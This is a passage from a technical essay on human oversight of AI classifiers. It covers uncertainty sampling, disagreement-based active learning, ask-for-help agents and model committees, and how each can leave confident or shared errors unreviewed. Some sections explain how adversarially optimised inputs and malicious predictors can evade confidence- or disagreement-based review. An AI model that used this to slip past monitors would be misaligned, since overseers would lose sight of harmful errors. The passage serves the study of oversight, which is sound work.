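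In the four-group example, the best threshold is w*, which wrongly puts the harmless half of C on the harmful side. Once DHM has enough evidence that the best threshold labels those cases harmful, it stops sending them to people for labels. From then on, 2.5% of cases get wrong labels that no person checks, even though the algorithm meets its proven guarantee. Random review would keep showing people these cases. A classifier limited to thresholds still couldn't get them right, but people would discover the mistakes. If the labels were reversed, the unseen cases would be harmful ones marked harmless.

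DHM's label cost is at most on the order of

θ (d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²),

where ε is now the permitted error above ν. Random labelling takes on the order of d/ε + dν/ε². For any class with a finite VC dimension, there are also data on which every active learner needs at least on the order of dν²/ε² labels. If ν is 5% and ε is 0.01%, then ν²/ε² is 250,000, before multiplying by d and θ. The figure for random labels, ν/ε², is 5 million. Active learning can therefore still help, but no longer exponentially. DHM never needs many more labels than ordinary supervised learning.

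CAL and DHM request every label they can't infer. Dasgupta calls such algorithms "mellow", and calls those that select the most informative cases "aggressive". When he wrote his survey, mellow algorithms were the only ones known to work for realistic data on which no hypothesis is perfect, and he called developing more aggressive ones the biggest open problem. Uncertainty sampling that selects the highest-scoring cases is aggressive, so the guarantees for CAL and DHM don't apply to it.

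### Average error and dangerous groups

Both label bounds concern error averaged over all cases. Suppose a filter judges 10 million outputs, of which 1,000, or 0.01%, belong to a dangerous group. A guarantee of at most 1% average error permits 100,000 wrong labels. The filter could mislabel every output in the dangerous group, and those errors would be only 1% of the number permitted.

If a group makes up a share p of cases, an average error of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/p within the group, capped at 100%. To guarantee that the filter gets at least 90% of the dangerous group right, its average error must be at most 0.001%. With random labelling, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε, so this target takes about 1,000 times as many labels as a 1% target. With CAL, the number grows only with log(1/ε), but for rare harms θ may be large enough to cancel the saving.

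This gap appears when CAL stops. If its assumption holds, every label it has inferred is correct, including those in the dangerous group. But once the worst remaining error is below the target, a developer may pick any hypothesis that still fits and use it on everything. If the dangerous group lies in the remaining disagreement region, that hypothesis may be wrong about all of it. With DHM, the permitted error is ν + ε, and no number of labels can reduce ν, so a dangerous group can lie entirely within those unavoidable errors.

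A developer who knows which groups matter can require a low error rate in each one. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) provides such a guarantee, although the usual disagreement-based method can't be applied directly. For G groups and a target of ε, its bound on the number of labels includes the term G log(1/ε)/ε². With ten groups and a 1% target, G/ε² alone is 100,000. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) points out that an existing method of this kind can need more labels than random labelling when the disagreement coefficient is large. Someone also has to name the groups and supply cases from each, which nobody can do for a kind of harm they haven't thought of.

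### Answering only when the answer is known

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) requires every answer to be accurate, rather than requiring accuracy on average. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know" and then sees the correct one. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen δ. The learner can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, so it also covers rare and out-of-distribution ones.

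The simplest learner of this kind uses the same disagreement check as CAL and never stops applying it. It answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree and asks when they don't. Every question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions for a class of |H| hypotheses.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular always starts a fight unless another regular, the peacemaker, is also there. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 questions to predict fights without error, even though there are over a million possible groups of customers. This works because the learner knows the form of the rule in advance. For a large class with no such structure, |H| − 1 questions is the kind of worst case that worried Christiano, in which each human answer rules out only one hypothesis.

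A learner that may not guess can need a very large number of questions, even for simple rules. Suppose an output is harmful only if it has every feature on an unknown list, drawn from n possible features. A learner that guesses "harmless" whenever it is unsure will make at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes or about a million questions. But each mistake is a harmful output that passed as harmless, so whether avoiding them justifies a million questions depends on how much harm one such output can do.

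Noisy answers increase the number of labels needed even more. If people disagree about a single ambiguous reply, it can take up to 185 labels to estimate how often they would call it harmful, to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues also assume that the correct rule is in the class, and they left open how to adapt the framework when it isn't. A later talk, *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), describes this assumption as a major limitation and aims to relax it.

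### Asking a mentor for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that acts over T rounds and can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of these probabilities. Even an average risk of one in 100,000 per round makes catastrophe almost certain (99.995%) within a million rounds, so a low average risk isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues want the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

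In general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Suppose there are a million rounds, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 120,000. The agent guesses wrong about 480,000 times and has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

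They escape this result by making three assumptions:

- A mentor answers whenever the agent asks. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an unsafe mentor means an unsafe agent.
- Advice carries over to similar inputs. If the agent follows the mentor's advice for input x′ when it faces input x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.
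- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class must be learnable even when an adversary picks every input, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must not be too concentrated on particular points.

The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which limits how often it departs from what the mentor would do. Before taking an action, it compares the input with earlier inputs for which the mentor recommended that action, and it asks for help if none is close enough. This limits the damage from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only on familiar inputs. The agent also asks about randomly chosen inputs, familiar or not, and updates its policy with the answers. The proof therefore relies on something like a random audit in which every input has a nonzero chance of being selected.

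*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowered the bound on requests for help and extended the result to settings where an action can permanently rule out better outcomes. In these settings, the agent must earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. If each input is a point in n dimensions, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and other factors.

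| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a request, in a million rounds | Rounds before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

These are upper bounds, so an agent might ask less often. But the same factor appears in the bound on the added risk of catastrophe, so the safety guarantee also improves extremely slowly in high dimensions. Plaut and colleagues call the query bound "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting from an existing dataset could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

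The problem is harder without a mentor. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can decline to act but has nobody to ask. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn which actions are beneficial.

### Which assumptions could hold for large neural networks?

The assumption that some hypothesis is always right is more plausible for a large neural network than for a threshold. Such a network can fit almost any set of labels, so some setting of its weights may well match every human judgement, provided that people don't contradict each other. But this flexibility makes it very hard to rule anything out, because for almost any new case, some settings that fit all the existing labels will classify it as harmful and others as harmless. The disagreement region then covers nearly every case, and CAL would send nearly all of them to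 a person. A smaller class would allow more inferences but would be less likely to contain a hypothesis that is always right. A committee of a few networks is only a small sample of the consistent set, and its members may all make the same error.

A network with a fixed number of weights, stored at fixed precision, belongs to a finite class, as some of the theorems require, but the resulting bounds are useless in practice. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, so Jamieson and colleagues' formula requires about 22 billion times θ labels to halve the error once. Networks often learn well from far fewer labels, so a bound that counts every possible setting greatly overstates the number needed for ordinary accuracy. But a safety argument based on what training usually produces would no longer be a proof that covers every hypothesis consistent with the labels.

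DHM also needs a training method that finds the best-fitting hypothesis. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, even for linear classifiers in high dimensions, and ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents a computationally efficient alternative with large label savings, but the savings depend on a related version of the disagreement coefficient. It also describes cases that can cause trouble for any algorithm that asks whenever it is uncertain. If people's labels for a case split evenly, more labels will never settle which answer is more likely.

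The bounds for CAL and DHM assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. This is doubtful for a deployed chatbot, whose users change and may try to provoke failures. Li and colleagues' framework allows for adversarial inputs, as does the ask-for-help result if the mentor's policy is simple enough. Local generalization is harder to judge. "Mix bleach with water" and "mix bleach with ammonia" differ by one word, but advice about one would be disastrous if applied to the other. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a suitable representation puts these two far apart, and that the agent only needs to measure the distances. They acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which remains a major open problem.

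The assumption that the mentor is reliable concerns people rather than networks. It could hold where experts can recognise a dangerous action and have time to answer before the agent acts, but it is much less likely to hold for outputs that experts can't evaluate. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

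## Does uncertainty sampling skip the cases a model is wrongly sure about?

Uncertainty sampling often skips the cases a model is wrongly sure about. It ranks cases by how uncertain the model is, and people review them from most to least uncertain until the budget runs out. Confident errors therefore rank near the bottom, among the cases the model labels confidently and correctly. But not all errors are confident, and in some settings uncertainty sampling shows people far more cases of a rare class than random review would.

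For a fixed model and pool, a group's enrichment depends on how many of its members have uncertainty scores above the cutoff for review. Suppose a filter screens 100,000 replies and people can review 1,000 of them. The filter labels 100 harmful replies "harmless", 30 with uncertainty scores above the cutoff and 70 with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling shows people 30 of the 100, while random review would show them one on average. But uncertainty sampling shows them none of the other 70, an enrichment of zero, while random review would have about a 50% chance of including at least one.

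If the 70 resemble the 30, skipping them hardly matters, because retraining on the 30 will probably correct the rest. Skipping them is a problem when the 70 share a feature that the 30 lack, such as a dialect or a technical vocabulary that the filter has learned to treat as safe.

### Missed clusters and missed classes

In Dasgupta's four-group example, uncertainty sampling never selected cases from a group that the starting labels had missed. Schütze and colleagues named this the missed cluster effect in a 2006 paper on text classification. *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) illustrates it with three clusters on a line, A, B and C, from left to right. A and C belong to one class and B to the other. If the starting labels come only from A and B, the classifier draws its boundary between those two and assigns everything to the right to B's class.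 It therefore misclassifies all of C, and its confidence is very high because C lies even further from the boundary than B.

Tomanek and colleagues call it a missed class when the missed cluster is a whole class. Missed classes are easier to study because researchers usually know which classes their data contain but not which clusters. Their experiments used named entity recognition, the task of marking the words in a text that name people, genes and so on. Each run started from 20 labelled sentences of one of four kinds: random sentences, sentences full of the rarer class, sentences with only the more common class, and sentences with no names at all. There were ten starting sets of each kind. The algorithm then repeatedly requested labels where the margin was smallest, for either 200 tokens (roughly, words) or 20 whole sentences at a time.

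The hardest test mixed newswire with biomedical articles. The rare class, names of people, made up about 0.6% of the words and never appeared in the same sentence as the common class, terms for cancers. In runs that started from sentences with no names, the algorithm selected no names in more than 4,000 words when it chose single words, and none in almost 30,000 when it chose sentences. Random samples of those sizes would have contained about 23 and 175 words from names. The classifier's average margin on the names stayed high throughout, so it was confident in its wrong labels. A developer who stopped there would have had a classifier that was reasonably good on cancer terms but had learned nothing about names.

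The runs did recover. Occasionally the classifier assigned a person's name to the common class with low confidence, so uncertainty sampling selected it for labeling, and the label revealed the error. This lowered the classifier's confidence on similar names, so sampling selected more of them and the classifier quickly learned the class. The recovery depended on a chance error, which is less likely when the class is rarer or less similar to what the classifier has already learned.

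A selection rule can skip a class for thousands of labels and still overtake random sampling later. When the algorithm chose sentences from the mixed text, only the starting sets full of the rare class led to better results on that class than random selection. When it chose single words, all four kinds of starting set beat random selection on average, because randomly chosen words are rarely names.

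Choosing whole sentences also helped when the classes occurred together. In a purely biomedical collection, 26% of the sentences with the common class also contained the rare one, and the missed class effect almost disappeared because people labelled words from the rare class in sentences selected for other reasons. Reviewers of a chatbot might get the same benefit from reading whole conversations instead of single replies, but only if dangerous replies tend to occur in conversations that also contain something the model is unsure about.

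### When the model has no label for the case

A more basic obstacle is that standard classifiers "cannot be uncertain about classes that they have never observed" (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Exemplar Guided Active Learning*). A classifier divides a total probability of one among the labels it knows, and none of the standard uncertainty scores accounts for the possibility that all of those labels are wrong.

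Hartford and colleagues study word senses, including those of "bass", which online refers to music orders of magnitude more often than to a fish. If every labelled sentence is about music, a classifier has only one label available and assigns it a probability of one, even for a sentence about fishing. Its entropy is then zero, the lowest possible. A classifier with labels for two musical senses might, by luck, split its probability between them and so send the fishing sentence to a person.

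A content filter with the labels "harmless", "rude" and "dangerous" can still have this problem, even though any new harm belongs under "dangerous", because it learned that label from particular examples. If those examples were all about weapons and poisons, the filter may confidently label a reply that reveals someone's home address "harmless".

However, models aren't always confident about groups missing from their labeled data. In *Interpretable Active Learning*, Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017) placed four clusters at the corners of a square, with the lower two in one class and the upper two in the other. They took all 50 starting labels from the lower left and upper right clusters. The classifier's boundary had to pass between those two clusters, so it ran through the two unlabeled ones. The model was therefore most uncertain about points in the unlabeled clusters, and it queried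 those points.

Whether uncertainty sampling skips an unseen group therefore depends on where the group lies relative to the boundary. The group lies beyond the known cases in Tomanek and colleagues' illustration and between them in this one. For a kind of harm nobody has seen yet, a developer can't tell in advance which illustration applies.

Phillips and colleagues also tested the effect of the starting labels on real records of whether people were arrested again within two years. They tried 150 random starting sets of 400 people each. If a starting set left the model unusually uncertain about a racial group, the model tended to still be unusually uncertain about that group after another 1,500 labels selected by active learning. The relationship was loose, explaining between 12% and 26% of the variation within each group, but active learning did not reliably even out the initial differences.

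### What uncertainty sampling optimises

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain why the starting labels have such a lasting effect. Let Z(θ) be the share of all cases that a classifier with parameters θ gets wrong. Z is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother loss ℓ, which also penalises correct answers that the classifier gives with little confidence. If people label random cases, training moves towards the parameters with the lowest average ℓ.

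Uncertainty sampling leads somewhere else. Suppose people label only cases whose score is within a small distance r of the boundary. Mussmann and Liang prove that, for a case z chosen in this way,

E[∇ℓ(z, θ)] = η∇Z_r(θ), with η > 0.

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and Z_r is a smoothed version of Z that approaches Z as r shrinks. Training moves against the gradient of ℓ, so on average it also lowers the share of errors. This happens because a small shift of the boundary changes the predicted labels only of cases close to it, so the true labels of those cases are enough to tell whether the shift would remove more errors than it adds.

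In Lewis and Gale's original experiments, for six of the ten categories, a classifier trained on 999 chosen examples did better on average than one trained on all 319,463. This surprising result arose because the chosen examples steered training towards fewer errors, while training on everything optimizes for a slightly different goal.

This also explains why uncertainty sampling sometimes fails. A process that tests only small shifts stops when no small shift helps, even if a large one would. Mussmann and Liang built a dataset of four clusters in which this can happen in four places, each with one cluster entirely misclassified. Starting from one labeled case from each class, uncertainty sampling ended with an error rate of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which two cases it started with. Random sampling ended at about 20%.

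In 2,860 runs of uncertainty sampling on 22 real datasets, with starting sets of between 2 and 7,000 labels, larger starting sets gave lower final errors and less variation between runs. For most datasets and most starting set sizes, uncertainty sampling had a higher average final error than random sampling. The proof that the process settles down assumes a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, but the argument about small shifts doesn't depend on convexity.

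Another drawback of minimising Z, as with any average error rate, is that the boundary with the fewest errors overall may misclassify every case in a small but dangerous group. Better starting labels would make uncertainty sampling more likely to find that boundary, but not more likely to find the group.

### Confidence far from the training data

Uncertainty sampling can miss out-of-distribution cases as well as the ordinary unlabelled cases discussed so far. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a common type of neural network can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data, even though it ought to be unsure about them.

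A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces joined at kinks. Past the last kink in any direction, the score for each label is a straight line. Unless two of these lines have the same slope, the gaps between them eventually grow without limit, and the probability the network assigns to one label approaches 100%.

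A tiny network shows this in one dimension. Let

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which simply equals x, and let σ(g(x)) be the predicted chance that input x is harmful. Suppose all the training cases lie between −3 and 3. The network is 73% confident at x = 1 and 95% confident at the edge of the data, x = 3. At x = 10, where it has seen nothing at all, it is 99.995% confident. The least-confidence score is about 0.05 at the edge and 0.00005 at x = 10, so uncertainty sampling would rank the strange case behind every case in the training range.

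Some classifiers do become uncertain far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, all the scores fade to zero there. Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities then become nearly equal, or about 50% each with two labels. They also note that temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, cannot fix a ReLU network's overconfidence, because the gap between its scores still grows without limit as inputs move away from the data.

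The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is bounded, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. They report how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which can be used to work out what reviewers would see. The last column of the table assumes a cutoff at which people review 5% of the familiar test images.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence, familiar | Mean confidence, unfamiliar | Unfamiliar images that people review |
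|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 99% | 82% | 63% |
| House numbers | Ten kinds of object | 98% | 73% | 65% |
| Ten kinds of object | House numbers | 95% | 80% | 22% |
| 100 kinds of object | House numbers | 75% | 57% | 14% |
| Ten kinds of object | Noise altered to raise confidence | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The networks were less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so uncertainty sampling would favour the unfamiliar ones. But the networks were still far too confident, given that these images belonged to none of their classes. If a large pool of object photographs contained a few house numbers, people who used uncertainty sampling to review about 5% of the pool would see 22% of the house numbers and miss the rest. That is more than four times the share they would see by reviewing images at random.

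In the last row, by contrast, Hein and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to make the network as confident as possible, and none of the results fell below the cutoff. An adversary who can search for confident errors in this way can reduce enrichment to zero. CVPR Daily, a conference newsletter, reported after an interview with Hein that a classifier's confidence "cannot be used for triggering human intervention". That is right for inputs designed to evade review but too strong for inputs that are merely unfamiliar, since uncertainty sampling would show people more of those than random review would.

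Training can reduce the problem, but more for some inputs than others. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on adjusted noise. For the network trained on ten kinds of object, mean confidence fell from 100% to 11% on such noise and from 80% to 26% on pictures of house numbers, but stayed at 76% on pictures from a set of 100 other kinds of object.

### When a rare class gets more review than chance

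The best evidence for uncertainty sampling comes from classes that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Ertekin, Huang and colleagues explain in *Learning on the Border* that once a classifier has been trained on some examples of both classes, the region around its boundary contains a sizeable share of the rare class but only a small fraction of the common one. A person labelling cases from that region therefore sees a more balanced mix than the pool contains.

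They measured this with support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the cases nearest to it, called support vectors. In a collection of news articles, articles about corn made up 2.3% of the total (one for about every 42 others) but 24% of the support vectors (one for about every three others). The people doing the labelling would have seen a somewhat lower share. The algorithm had gone through 11.6% of the articles by the time it levelled off, so even if it had found every article about corn, their share could have risen at most about 8.6-fold (1/0.116), to about 20%. All 18 datasets showed the same pattern, with between 4 and 42 common cases for each rare one.

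Hartford and colleagues cite *Class Imbalance and Active Learning* (Attenberg and Ertekin, 2013) for this balancing effect under moderate imbalance. They add that under extreme imbalance, the budget may run out before people see any examples of the rare class.

Attenberg and Provost (2009) compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, while working on a system to keep advertisements away from pages with pornography, hate speech and similar content. Such pages can make up from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. On six datasets with 20 to 200 common cases for each rare one, uncertainty sampling almost always produced better classifiers than random sampling. They then removed rare cases from one dataset until the ratio was 10,000 to one. At that ratio, neither method could reliably find a single rare case in 10,000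 draws. A random sample of that size has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, so uncertainty sampling had lost its advantage without clearly doing worse than random sampling.

The most direct observation of confident errors comes from the same work. In a collection of newsgroup posts, science posts were the rare class, about one in 80. Uncertainty sampling improved quickly, stalled for a long stretch and then improved again. Attenberg and Provost plotted where each science post stood in the classifier's ranking after every round. During the stall, the classifier still placed some groups of science posts firmly in the common class, and the algorithm reached them only after it had used up the less certain cases. Even near the end, when the classifier scored very well overall, the new labels had not changed the predictions for some groups of science posts at all. A class can therefore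 have high enrichment on average while reviewers never see some of its forms.

Much of the problem with rare classes, and with rare forms of a class, is that the starting labels may contain no examples of them. If hate speech makes up 1% of the pages, and one coded variety of it makes up 0.01%, then 500 random starting labels will almost certainly include hate speech but probably not the coded variety. Uncertainty sampling will then find more hate speech than random review would. Whether it finds the coded variety depends on whether the classifier is uncertain about those pages.

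### Reviews spent on cases the model cannot learn

Uncertainty sampling can waste the labeling budget even when the model's doubts are justified. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse.

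To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded a model's confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, that confidence stayed low throughout. Some of these questions asked about words written in the picture, which the models couldn't read. Others required outside knowledge or had several acceptable answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held many things. The active-learning methods selected large numbers of these questions first and moved on to easier ones only as these ran low. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly questions of this kind, the methods became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection.

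For a developer who wants accuracy, those labels were wasted. An overseer might value them more, since they show where the model fails, but they use up reviews that could have gone to other cases. If hard questions make up a quarter of the pool and fill the whole budget, the other three quarters get no reviews. In a system that receives new cases every day, this could go on indefinitely, because retraining doesn't reduce the model's doubt about questions it cannot learn to answer.

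Doubtful cases can be poor training material for another reason. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling*, compared random sampling with uncertainty sampling on 15 datasets with many features and few labels. Random sampling often gave lower error at small labeling budgets. This happened even when the researchers measured uncertainty by distance from the true boundary, so mistaken confidence cannot be the explanation. Cases close to the true boundary barely differ in the feature that determines the label, so a classifier with few labels and many features relies on irrelevant differences instead. Uncertainty sampling improved when the researchers removed the cases nearest the boundary or began with more labels. These results make it less likely, at least when labels are few, that retraining on doubtful cases will correct the confident errors that nobody reviewed.

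### How well does a language model's confidence track its errors?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 99% of the labels it gives with 99% confidence are correct. Developers often check this before they rely on a confidence score, but a calibrated model can still make many confident errors. If a calibrated filter labels a million replies "harmless" with 99% confidence, 10,000 of them are harmful. Uncertainty sampling will show people none of these 10,000 as long as there are enough less certain replies to fill the budget. A random review of 10,000 replies from that million would include about 100 of the harmful ones.

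Calibration is also an average, and the errors may not be spread evenly. Suppose 1,000 of the million replies are in a language that was scarce in the training data, and the filter is wrong about 500 of them. If it is wrong about 9,500 of the other 999,000, its accuracy is still 99%, and a calibration test on the whole million would find no problem. Yet the filter gives both groups the same uncertainty score, even though its error rate is 50% in the scarce language and about 1% elsewhere.

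Hein and colleagues' theorem does not carry over directly to language models. These models take text made from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can scale an input up without limit, and they typically rescale their internal values at every layer. Their confidence on unfamiliar text therefore has to be measured. The experiments described here don't show how confident today's language models would be, because they used image classifiers, models that answer questions about pictures, and fairly simple text classifiers. Today's language models are trained on far more varied text, so fewer requests will be entirely new to them. That could make confident errors rarer without making the remaining ones easier to find.

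A developer can measure a language model's confidence by taking the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by having the model state a percentage. These measures may rank the same cases differently, and if so, each would leave a different set of errors unreviewed. If a model makes the same mistake every time, counting agreement will make it look certain. Ye and Benton found no gain from choosing the outputs on which repeated grades varied most, but they measured how much the reward model improved, not how many of its errors were confident ones.

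A developer could measure that by taking cases that people have already labelled and counting what share of the model's errors falls below the review cutoff. In the example with 100 mislabelled replies, the share is 70%. The developer has to count each kind of case separately, because a low overall share can hide a share of 100% for one language or one type of harm. The developer also has to use cases that people chose without looking at the model's confidence. Labels left over from uncertainty sampling won't work, because they come almost entirely from above the cutoff.

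## Does disagreement between models reveal what one model misses?

When a model is confidently wrong, its uncertainty scores don't show the error, but a second model may answer differently. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case in which a second model, added only to save money, disagreed with the first about a single translation. The disagreement exposed an error that had passed as correct.

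This method works best when at least one committee member is right wherever a mistake would be dangerous. Every dangerous mistake by another member then produces a disagreement, which the system can send to a person. No member has to be good overall, and nobody has to know which one is right. Some committees come close. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 language models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, but some model had the correct answer for at least about nine in ten of the vote's errors, so a person who reviewed every disagreement would have seen those errors.

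### One good predictor among bad ones

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor turned the best case into an algorithm in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. It starts with n predictors of how a person would answer a question. One is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad or even malicious, and nobody knows which is which. Christiano had proposed searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and putting those to a person. Taylor objected that a malicious predictor could disagree on purpose about some strange question, and so get the system to ask a person something harmful. In Taylor's version, the system takes questions only as they arrive:

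1. Compare the answers of the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If they differ significantly, ask a person, use that answer, and score each predictor on how well it predicted it.
3. Otherwise, give the answer on which they agree.

As long as the good predictor is among the high scorers, acting on their consensus is safe for the same reason that skipping cases outside the disagreement region is safe. If the predictors give definite answers and the good one never errs, the system asks at most n − 1 questions, the same limit as for Li and colleagues' simplest learner. Taylor hoped to prove that, in general, the number of questions would not be much more than proportional to n, but was still working on the algorithm.

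The models may also disagree when the system can't wait for a person to answer. Taylor suggests predicting which questions will come up and asking some of them in advance. The search for these questions has to be weak, because a powerful search could let malicious predictors influence what the person sees.

The hardest assumption to meet is that one predictor is good on every question, since developers of a committee of neural networks have no guarantee that any member is. The best case requires less, because different members can be right on different questions, but dropping members that score badly then becomes risky. For example, one predictor might be poor at medical questions but be the only one that recognises a certain chemical hazard. If it is dropped because of its medical answers, the remaining predictors will agree on the wrong answer when the hazard comes up.

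### Errors that every member shares

Suppose five models label cases "harmful" or "harmless", and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on 0.2^5 of the cases, or about 0.03%. In a pool of 100,000, that is 32 cases. Catching the other errors takes a lot of review, because the models disagree on 67% of the pool. Reviewers also can't tell from a four-to-one vote whether the dissenter is right, and in this example the dissenter is wrong 64 times as often as it is right.

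Now suppose that all five members get the same 15% of cases wrong. Each member is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but at least 15,000 errors in the pool produce no disagreement, and adding more members that share these errors doesn't help. The committee still disagrees on about 22,000 other cases, more than enough to fill 1,000 reviews. People would see none of the shared errors, while a random review of 1,000 cases would include about 150.

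Real committees fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors (zero if the errors are independent), both models are wrong on a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of the cases. When both error rates equal p, it follows that the second model exposes a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the first one's errors. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time would both be wrong on 0.01% of cases if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.31%, about 31 times as many. Among accurate models, nearly all the shared misses therefore come from correlation.

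Gorbett and colleagues measured how often disagreement between models reveals errors, using 15 language models and a mix of true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activations. On average, the second model in a pair exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. When they used the models' own yes-or-no outputs instead, up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, depending on the dataset.

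A consistency check can detect some shared errors without human labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is more than 72, both have made a mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. The check therefore works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want to use.

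### What kind of disagreement fills the queue?

Models can disagree because some lack knowledge that others have, because a message is ambiguous, or because the people whose judgements they learned from have different values. As Christiano noted, a human label helps only where knowledge is missing. It can't settle whether a joke about a politician is offensive if reviewers would be evenly split.

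Two models can vote differently because both are unsure or because they strongly disagree. If they put the chance of harm at 49% and 51%, their votes differ even though both estimates are close to even. If they put it at 5% and 95%, at least one of them must be badly wrong about how people would judge the case. Comparing the probabilities instead of the votes separates these situations, provided the probabilities reflect what each model has learned.

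Evidence suggests that cases people find unclear or disagree on take up more than their share of the review queue. In a test reported in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), people had found 21 of 100 cases unclear, and those 21 accounted for 61% of the times five language models departed from the human consensus. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it, on items that 100 people had also labelled. The models tended to disagree more where the people did, but the correlation was a modest 0.30, so much of the models' disagreement must have other causes.

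Cases that divide people are also not necessarily the ones where a model makes its most serious mistakes. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap moderation model on 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of human raters who had called it toxic. The model's confidence was almost unrelated to how divided the raters were. Its uncertainty across six narrower questions, about threats, insults and so on, was much better at finding divisive comments, but its confidence better predicted which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes. Both signals came from a single model, but a developer who uses a committee of models also has to choose whether the review queue is meant to catch divisive cases or serious mistakes.

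This kind of disagreement can help someone write a moderation policy, but it doesn't help find clear-cut harms that every model misses, like the cleaning tip in the earlier example.

### Committees built from one model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to separate what a reward model doesn't know from noise in human preferences. They fine-tuned a set of reward models from one pretrained language model. The reward models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and in the human comparisons used to train them. To check whether disagreement tracked error, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a model whose label probabilities they knew exactly. The correlation between the reward models' disagreement and their actual error was 0.25 with three models and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most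 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people label worked no better than choosing at random.

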